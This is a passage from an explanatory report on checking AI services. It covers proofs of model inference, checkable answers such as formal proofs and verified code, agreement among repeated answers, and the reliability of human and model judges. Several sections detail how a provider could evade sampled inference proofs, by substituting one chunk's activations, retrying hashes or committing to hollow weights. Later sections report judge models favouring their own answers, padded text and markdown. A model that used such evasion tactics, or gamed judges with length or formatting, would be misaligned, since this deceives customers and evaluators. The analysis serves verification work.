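A provider could serve the integer version itself, so that the proof covers the text the customer receives. The specification should then name that version and state its accuracy, because the proof does not cover the original model. For example, an early integer version of TinyLlama stored the numbers passed between layers in 12 bits and wrote nonsense, but a provider could have produced equally valid proofs for that output. Keeping about 24 bits raised its agreement with the original from 16% to around 90% when both versions continued the same text.

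If the provider instead serves the floating-point version and proves an integer rerun afterwards, it will often be unable to prove an answer it produced honestly. Song adds that these failures would leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden internal values. A successful rerun also does not prove that the floating-point run took place.

### Proving only part of the computation

A provider can reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving only a random part of the inference. Lim and Yong divide Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks, splitting each transformer block into two. The provider runs the model and commits to the numbers that pass between all the chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. In the test, it also proved three of the remaining 161.

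If exactly one of the 161 is wrong, the audit finds it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. Over 160 independent audits of the same fault, the chance of finding it at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{161}\right)^{160} \approx 0.95$$

Some ways of cheating affect many more chunks. With $b$ for the number of wrong chunks and $s$ for the number sampled, the chance of detection is $1 - \binom{161-b}{s}/\binom{161}{s}$, which gives:

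| Wrong chunks | Detected with 3 samples | Audits needed for 95% | Detected with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 160 | 12.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 20 | 66.3% |
| 80 | 87.5% | 2 | more than 99.99% |
| 161 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

A provider that used coarser weights throughout would make nearly every chunk wrong, and the first audit would almost certainly catch it. Sampling is much weaker against a provider that wants to change the answer and is willing to do all the computation. If the landlords' association again ran the service, it could put the real lease through the first chunk, then substitute the numbers the model would have computed from a lease with filler in place of the penalty clause, and run the rest honestly. The checks at both ends would pass, and because only one chunk would be wrong, the audit would miss it 98% of the time.

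The 160 audits don't help a customer who has one summary, because each audit has to be an independent chance to catch the same trick. The customer could ask for a proof of every chunk, which the provider can produce from the same sealed trace if it has kept the data. Proving all 47 chunks for TinyLlama took 1,256 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for seven. Lim and Yong have not attempted a full proof for the 70B model. Their partial run on that model was limited to eight tokens, and computing the integer trace took 13.5 hours before the 21-minute proof could begin.

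Packing several requests into one trace saves time. Lim and Yong proved twelve short TinyLlama requests together in 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for separate proofs. But all twelve shared one random selection of chunks, so an auditor who counted them as twelve independent audits would overestimate the chance of detection.

The provider also must not control which chunks are sampled. If a hash of the sealed trace determines the sample, the provider can alter the trace slightly and try again until the sample misses the false chunk. On the small GPT-2 model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With only three chunks sampled from the 70B model, the first attempt nearly always succeeds. Full proofs can safely use hashes for their random choices because each attempt has a negligible chance of success, about one in $10^{31}$ for Sable. A sampled proof needs a random number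 from the auditor or a public source after the provider has sealed the trace. The provider must also be able to seal only one trace per request.

### Proving native arithmetic within tolerances

FlashProve-Next, Song's design, also relies on sampling but keeps the floating-point model. The provider serves answers as usual while recording the numbers that enter and leave each operation. It later commits to this record and proves a random selection of the operations. The proof recomputes each selected operation from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is close enough. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, rounding errors from earlier layers don't build up.

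The amount of rounding error a proof must accept depends on the operation. If a service stores the number 100 in a common 16-bit format, rounding can change it by up to about 0.4, so the proof has to accept anything from 99.6 to 100.4. But a fixed percentage doesn't work for every result. If a result of 1 comes from subtracting 999 from 1,000, rounding could have changed it by several units. Song calculates a separate tolerance for each operation from its inputs. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations from honest runs.

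Lim and Yong caution that small errors in each layer, all within tolerance, can combine to steer the final output, citing networks that Zamir constructed to behave this way. Song doesn't claim that two acceptable runs will produce the same text.

The method also covers random sampling. A secret key in the commitment and nonces from the customer and the provider determine the random numbers. The proof recomputes the logits and accepts a token if logits within the tolerance could have produced it. But the first version doesn't let customers choose the sampling settings, so it could verify a summary sampled at temperature 0.8 only if the provider had committed to that temperature beforehand.

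Song sets two thresholds, both 0.5 by default. At these defaults, the proof guarantees that operations outside the tolerance account for less than half of the compute, and that less than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. The computation threshold applies separately to processing the prompt and generating the answer. Otherwise, a provider could pass by processing a long prompt correctly and then generating the answer with a cheap model.

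Song writes that a provider could skip or replace just under half on every response and still be accepted. The numbers in the paper suggest that detection is better than this. The proof samples 105 tokens, and all of them have to pass. If the provider replaced 49%, the chance of passing would be $0.51^{105}$, or about one in $5 \times 10^{30}$. Smaller changes are the practical weakness:

| Share of tokens that break the rule | Chance of passing one attempt |
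|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in a 1,000-token summary) | 90% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1 in 15 billion |

The provider can also retry with a new random salt if a hash selects the samples. It would need about 200 attempts on average to get 5% past the check, and even 15 billion attempts may be feasible if each takes only a few hashes. One replaced token can decide whether the summary goes on to early termination, but Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the design's goals. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples in total instead of 315 and make proofs take 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a single replaced token in a 1,000-token summary would go undetected about half the time.

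A long document like the lease gives the provider more ways to skip work. Attention assigns tiny weights to many earlier tokens, and leaving those tokens out changes the result by no more than rounding does. For one 4-billion-parameter model and prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a provider could skip up to 34% to 55% of the computation this way, or 19% to 37% if the proof also checks an additional value from the attention step. A provider could also avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt by setting the model's internal values for it to zero after the first few layers. Song considers this method too exotic to be worth preventing, but has not measured how it affects the answers.

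The design is also much less tested than FlashProve. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, using about half the default number of samples. Song has not yet completed the argument that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the advertised model. A provider can commit to a weak model, advertise it as a strong one and still produce a valid proof for every answer. With open weights, the customer or an auditor can compute Sable's commitment from the published files and compare it with the provider's. With secret weights, the customer needs an outside auditor, as with attestation. Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators could use proofs to confirm that the model they test is the one the provider serves. The provider would also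 have to show every customer the same commitment, for example by publishing it in a transparency log.

Lim and Yong cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a large model whose secret weights make the computation trivial. The answers still pass verification because the proof establishes that the output follows from the committed weights but doesn't measure how much computing the provider did. The attack fails if the customer can check that the committed weights are those of a known public model.

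A proof also leaves the choice of seed open unless the system fixes the seed. Sable uses the customer's nonce, but in FlashProve-Next the provider also contributes a random number. Song does not try to stop the provider from testing many numbers and keeping the answer it prefers.

Unlike the signed receipt, a complete proof would show that the model's computation included page 34 of the lease, where the penalty clause is. The model could still have misread the clause or given it too little weight to mention it. If the specified model writes that the lease contains no penalty, the provider can prove that the model produced that sentence as easily as it could for a true one.

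## Answers whose content can be checked, and those whose content cannot

For some requests, the customer can check the answer without knowing what produced it. If a model answers that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. The customer may still have paid for a model that never ran, but the factorisation is right whichever model found it.

Sampling randomness does no harm here and can even help. The provider can draw many answers, check each one and return the first that passes. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 44 attempts is

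$$1 - 0.9^{44} \approx 0.99$$

On average, the first success comes at the tenth attempt. At temperature 0, the provider would mostly get the same failure 44 times.

The method is only as reliable as the check. Suppose the model can't solve the problem at all, and the check accepts 2% of wrong answers. After 44 attempts, the chance that at least one wrong answer has passed is $1 - 0.98^{44}$, or 59%. Checking by multiplication has no such error rate, but most other checks do.

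### Formal proofs

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can trust the result without reading those lines, but someone still has to read the final statement and its definitions to confirm that they express Fermat's theorem.

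That is fairly easy for a famous theorem. For most questions, someone first has to translate ordinary language into Lean, and a small slip can change the meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a set such as the numbers from 0 to 1 has a highest point, meaning there is a point $x$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$. If the translator swaps the order, the statement becomes "for every $y$ there is an $x$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$". Lean also accepts a proof of this version, which is trivial because $x$ can be $y$ itself.

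Translation can also turn a false claim into a provable one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) repeats an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), a test of translation programs. The example contains a deliberate mistake: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One program translated the step but declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. *FaithformBench* calls this silent correction.

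Such errors are more common when the original reasoning is wrong, which is when a check matters most. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student's mistake kept the Lean version from compiling, so the system corrected it. Another translation system that Tolmach and Klaus cite got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

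### Programs

A program can come with a proof that it meets its specification, but the specification may require very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

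They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing verified programs. On a set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those included no condition on the result. For these, the verifier confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. The researchers' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, most likely because many of the specifications didn't match what the task required.

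Anthropic reduced this problem by starting from developers' existing tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test tries only some. For each of the 239 entry points, they show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

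The proofs apply to a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux, and they don't rule out other bugs. A library that unpacked a file into the wrong text without crashing would still pass. To rule that out, the proof needs a definition of the correct output. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. Even a proof of that kind doesn't cover the software the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a different, verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime.

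Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests, which accept some incorrect programs and reject some correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real programming tasks. A task counts as solved if the model's patch, or code change, passes the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

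Some of those patches may have been correct, because stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that for 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests required details of the reference solution. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before counting the failures.

OpenAI found that the original tests had the same fault. It reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, with at least six engineers examining each one. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that in at least 59.4% of these tasks, the tests rejected correct patches. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, since o3 solved them reliably. The benchmark's tasks had already been carefully selected. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators had examined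 1,699 candidate tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Users have since reported problems with 119 of its 731 public tasks. A revised version changed 102 of these, 75 of them because the tests enforced details, such as exact wording, that the tasks did not specify.

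### Quotations and citations

Software can confirm a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. Checking a citation also requires determining whether the passage supports the claim.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) scores these two things separately. Its receipts tie each claim in an agent's answer to the passage it cites, the version of the document and the steps that led to the answer. Without this link, someone could attach a genuine citation to a different claim. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions and rejected all 144 receipts in which the researchers had altered a quotation, a hash or the order of events. These checks assume that the recording software logs the run accurately.

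The paper's simplest rule for checking support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. All 16 claims designed to fool this rule passed, with valid receipts. Suppose page 34 of the lease reads "A tenant who leaves early must pay a penalty of two months' rent." The rule would accept the opposite claim, "A tenant who leaves early need not pay a penalty," because six of its eight words appear in the passage (the rule ignores one-letter words).

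A better rule also looks for contradictions and for conflicting numbers or names. On 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, it accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32.3% for word matching, but it rejected about 15% of the supported ones. On held-out error types, it accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims, compared with 12.5% for a language model acting as judge. A cited claim can also pass every check and still be false if its source is wrong.

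### Why open requests have no general check

Thousands of different texts would be acceptable responses to "Summarise this lease", and the request contains no rule for telling them from unacceptable ones.

Checking the model's arithmetic also cannot reveal some of the relevant facts, such as whether a court would enforce the penalty under local law or whether the landlord usually waives it.

The standard also depends partly on preference. A tenant with a dog may want to read about pets first, while one who expects a job offer in another city needs the terms for leaving early.

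It helps if the customer writes down exactly what they want. "List every payment a tenant could owe, with page numbers" leaves much less open than "summarise". But the customer has to decide what belongs in the request, and no check can show that they remembered everything they care about.

Even without a general check, a customer can prove that an open-ended answer is bad, for example by showing that one sentence in a summary is false.

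None of this follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "returns the largest number in any list". If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. To see why, take any program P and write a new one that runs P, discards the result and then returns the largest number in the list it was given. The new program has the property exactly if P eventually stops. An algorithm that could always decide the property could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

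This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove particular programs correct. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's 239 proofs, because they limit input size and memory, so the number of cases is finite. It also doesn't apply to the lease summary, which is a finished text rather than a program.

The summary has no general check because it has no specification. Software has the same problem when a program breaks an unwritten rule. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so the same detector works for all of them. But an online shop that accepts the same voucher twice doesn't crash, and an automatic tool will miss the fault unless someone gives it the rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of finding such bugs with language models. The simplest worked best, though finding no bugs this way doesn't prove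 that there are none.

Other checks are possible but laborious, and the work they require can shrink. The developers of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, needed years of expert work to verify it, while Anthropic's proofs took a few weeks. Comparing every sentence of the summary with all 40 pages of the lease used to take a lawyer. A model can now do much of that work for very little money, though the comparison still doesn't settle what the summary should have included.

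### Agreement among repeated answers

If nobody can check an answer directly, the customer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't matter. With $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose the customer asks ten times what a tenant owes for leaving early. Seven answers are "two months' rent", two are "one month's rent" and one is "nothing". The entropy is 0.80. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides this by the logarithm of the number of answers, which gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.

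High entropy is a useful warning, since answers that contradict each other can't all be right. Low entropy is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because ten answers from one model are not independent. If the provider truncated the lease at page 30, the model could wrongly answer "nothing" all ten times, with an entropy of 0.

Models also repeat mistakes without any such fault in the service. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 vs. 0.060), but the AUC for telling them apart was only 0.58, little better than guessing. TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, because models learn these misconceptions from people and repeat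 them confidently. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that the original semantic entropy paper treats confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

The same work suggests that repeated sampling would expose some mistakes. In nine models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred when the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 20%. In those cases, several samples would probably include the right answer, though the customer might not know which one it was.

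The score also depends on the settings. *HACK* (2025) found that models gave even more wrong answers with certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A provider could therefore make a service look more reliable by lowering the temperature. A model that always replies "I don't know" also has low entropy, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy can't distinguish such refusals from confident correct answers. For citations, the same paper found that the signal reversed, so a verifier has to look up the source.

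### What the customer can check in the lease summary

The lease is a good case for checking because it is the authority on its own wording. If the summary states what a clause requires, the customer can compare the statement with the clause. Other statements depend on more than the lease:

| Statement in the summary | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rent is due "on the first day of each month" | Search the lease for the quoted words | Whether another clause makes an exception |
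| Rent of 1,200 a month comes to 14,400 a year | Multiply by 12 | Whether the rent can rise during the year |
| The tenant pays for minor repairs (page 12) | Read page 12 | Which repairs are minor |
| There is no penalty for leaving early | Read all 40 pages; one clause is enough to refute it | Whether a fee under another name is a penalty |
| A court would enforce the penalty | Look up the law and similar cases | How a judge would decide |
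| The lease is fair to tenants | Compare it with other leases | What counts as fair |

Searching for the word "penalty" is not enough to check the statement that there is no penalty, because the search would miss a clause that calls it an "early termination charge".

The customer's actual complaint is about something the summary omitted, so there is no sentence to compare with the lease. If they had asked for every payment a tenant could owe, the provider could have extracted the payments from the lease and sampled new answers until one mentioned them all. For the request they did send, that list would only show what the summary left out. It might include the penalty, a charge for lost keys and a fee for late rent, and someone would still have to decide which of these a summary needs to mention.

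## Scoring answers with language models and human raters

Deciding which charges a summary needs to mention takes judgement. Human raters can score or compare answers, and so can a language model, called a judge model. A single verdict is only an opinion, but verdicts on many summaries can show how often a service writes good summaries, as long as somebody also measures how often the verdicts are wrong.

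Suppose a tenants' association wants to know what share of the service's summaries a tenant could rely on. It collects summaries of many leases, asks housing lawyers to rate some of them and uses a judge model to rate the rest.

### From "good" to a rubric

A narrow question such as "Would a tenant who read only this summary know about every large payment?" is better than "Is this summary good?", which each lawyer will read differently. A rubric goes further and splits the question into criteria that a rater can check one at a time. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, uses rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries points, which can be negative, and that the grader marks whether the answer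 meets it.

The association's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct rent and due date | 3 |
| Gives the deposit and the conditions for its return | 3 |
| States the penalty for leaving early and its amount | 5 |
| Explains who pays for repairs | 2 |
| Contains a statement that the lease contradicts | −6 |

A summary that omits the penalty but gets everything else right scores 8 out of 13, or 62%. So does one that covers the rent and the penalty but leaves out the deposit and repairs. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this fault compensating credit, and suggests calculating how much of the score an answer can keep after failing an essential requirement. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than ten of its 30 criteria. Such a threshold wouldn't help here, because a summary could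 pass it without mentioning the penalty. If the association thinks the penalty is essential, it has to make that criterion compulsory.

Criteria also have to be specific. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and improves rubrics, ignores items such as "the response is well-organized" when it checks whether a rubric covers a request. It counts a requirement as covered only if an answer that violates it would lose points.

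Someone still has to choose the criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) tested programs that draft rubrics from documents about mergers and acquisitions. The programs' final short rubrics left out some of the expert lawyers' criteria, many of which the programs had proposed as candidates but not selected. The test used only four unseen tasks, and the paper acknowledges that the lawyers' rubrics reflect professional judgement and are not uniquely correct.

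Even a careful rubric covers only part of what makes an answer good. A lease summary can meet every criterion and still bury a penalty in a long paragraph about pets. A rubric written for ordinary leases also has no points for mentioning an unusual clause, such as one that lets the landlord enter at any time without notice.

### Collecting the ratings

Before the lawyers start, the association's coordinator removes anything that identifies the provider or the model and shuffles the summaries separately for each lawyer. Otherwise, a lawyer who dislikes one company may mark its summaries down, and lawyers who all read in the same order may all be stricter or more tired when they reach the same summaries near the end.

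At least two lawyers rate each summary, without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge model's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used people to check a judge model, but acknowledges that its labelling form showed them the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls people towards the same answer, so the measured agreement may be too high.

The coordinator also mixes in cases with known answers, such as an otherwise accurate summary with the rent changed from 1,200 to 2,100. A lawyer who accepts several of these is reading too quickly. A trial round with such cases can also expose unclear instructions. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking the draft instructions against a list of common faults before any expert sees them, since experts' time is expensive.

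### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two lawyers each rate the same 100 summaries. Each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 80:

| | Lawyer B accepts | Lawyer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Lawyer A rejects | 10 | 10 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high. But if both lawyers had accepted 80 summaries at random, they would both have accepted 64% and both rejected 4%, and so agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could:

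$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is so low here because, as the table shows, only ten of the 30 summaries rejected by either lawyer were rejected by both. The association mainly wants to find bad summaries, and those are the ones the lawyers agree on least.

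Kappa compares two raters who sort answers into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing ratings and numerical scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same summary, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Suppose two lawyers score three summaries from 1 to 5, and their scores are 5 and 4, 3 and 3, and 1 and 2. If only identical scores count as agreement, alpha is 0.29. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between scores, $D_o$ is 0.67, $D_e$ is 4 and alpha is 0.83. The higher alpha describes these lawyers better, because they rank the summaries in the same order and never differ by more than a point. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

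### Rater error and legitimate disagreement

Suppose one lawyer rejects a summary for omitting the penalty and another accepts it. If the second lawyer overlooked the clause on page 34, pointing to the page will correct the error. But if the second lawyer read the clause and decided that a short summary can leave it out, the two disagree about what a summary is for, and more training won't make either of them wrong.

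Better instructions can reduce some disagreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) attributes its low agreement partly to having raters label whole sentences, when shorter passages might have worked better. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier use, agreement among the experts rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second.

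Some disagreement also comes from the texts being rated. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed on 93% of the texts that language models also labelled consistently, but on only 60% of those on which the models disagreed. Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the person but 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the person had said.

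To separate errors and guesses from legitimate disagreement, the coordinator can give each lawyer some of the same summaries again a few weeks later and ask for reasons. If a lawyer's verdict changes without a reason, it was probably an error or a guess. If both lawyers repeat their verdicts and cite the same clause, the disagreement is legitimate, and the association should report it ("six of ten lawyers would accept this summary") because a majority vote would hide it. A judge model's score can also change a lot depending on which expert judgments it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge model that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority in only 51%.

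### Judge models since MT-Bench

Paying lawyers to read thousands of summaries is too expensive. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace human raters, and most current work on judge models builds on their study. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, contains 80 questions, each with a follow-up. People and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, and GPT-4 matched the human preference more than 80% of the time. The model judges also favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the cost of a comparison at 0.1 to 1.5 cents, depending on the judge.

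The 80% figure makes judges look better than they are because it leaves out pairs that people called a tie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and calculated agreement in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, although it matched people on 85% of pairs. Most of the gap between these two figures probably comes from ties, which the kappa calculation seems to include. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but with an 85% match rate, that would give a kappa of 0.77. Soumik counted ties and found that the best judge agreed with people on 71% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.549.

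Judges can do much better when a question has a right answer. On JudgeBench, which labels answers as objectively correct or incorrect, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 in tests by Norman and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so doing well on one kind of question is weak evidence of doing well on another. The association would therefore have to test its judge on lease summaries.

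Medicine has the most comparisons of model judges with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* collected 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, with 6,200 physician verdicts on single criteria and found an average F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. A judge cannot be expected to agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 answers and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's or the judge's labels. On the hardest category, kappa was 0.54 between the experts and 0.52 between the judge and an expert.

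*CQA-Eval* (2025) found that more detailed instructions could bring GPT-4o's ratings closer to experts' on whether a medical answer was correct, but broad instructions worked better for rating whether it was relevant.

### Position, length and formatting

A judge has position bias if its choice between two answers depends on which one comes first. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose its favoured position about 69% of the time.

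The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, order affected the verdict in 908 pairs. The judge picked the second summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first in both orders for one. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in that test, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks.

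Soumik tested five judges for position bias using pairs of identical answers and found almost none. This is weak evidence that the judges are unbiased, because "tie" is the obvious verdict on two identical texts. The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

For length and formatting, Soumik wrote pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no more informative. In another, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other plain prose. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

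| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs, so they could tell when a longer answer was better.

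Norman and colleagues came to a different conclusion about length. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including three that strongly preferred padding in Soumik's test. Soumik's pairs are better evidence on whether padding can raise a score, because their extra length adds nothing useful. A provider that makes its model wordier might therefore earn more per answer and get better ratings.

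Newer judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in their daily work, and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling the length of an answer was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. Some of this may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

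### Do judges prefer their own answers?

That study was designed mainly to measure self-preference. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both numbers refer to the same answer, so writing good answers does not in itself raise a model's self-preference score. The judges were not told which model had written each answer.

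All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Removing the rubric made little difference. Because the physicians' review was incomplete, the study does not show whether a model's ranking of its own answers or the other models' ranking is closer to an expert's.

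Earlier experiments had exaggerated judges' preference for their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) repeated four of them with an extra control. They took the questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its competitor's, replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and compared how likely the judge was to vote for each. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave 39.1% of its vote to its own inferior answers, only 6.8 percentage points more than to the replacements. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference came from judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Ansari and colleagues did not use this control, though they compared each judge with seven others on the same text.

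Writing style may explain much of the remaining self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. All ten models then scored the choices. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

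In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 out of 7 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction when they revealed the models' names, perhaps because a name is a less explicit sign that an answer is the judge's own. In either case, the coordinator should remove all labels.

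Using judges from several developers also helps. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas", so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. Panels of judges were more accurate and less biased than single judges.

### Running the same judge again

Judge models sample their verdicts like any other output, so the same judge can accept a summary in one run and reject it in the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.563.

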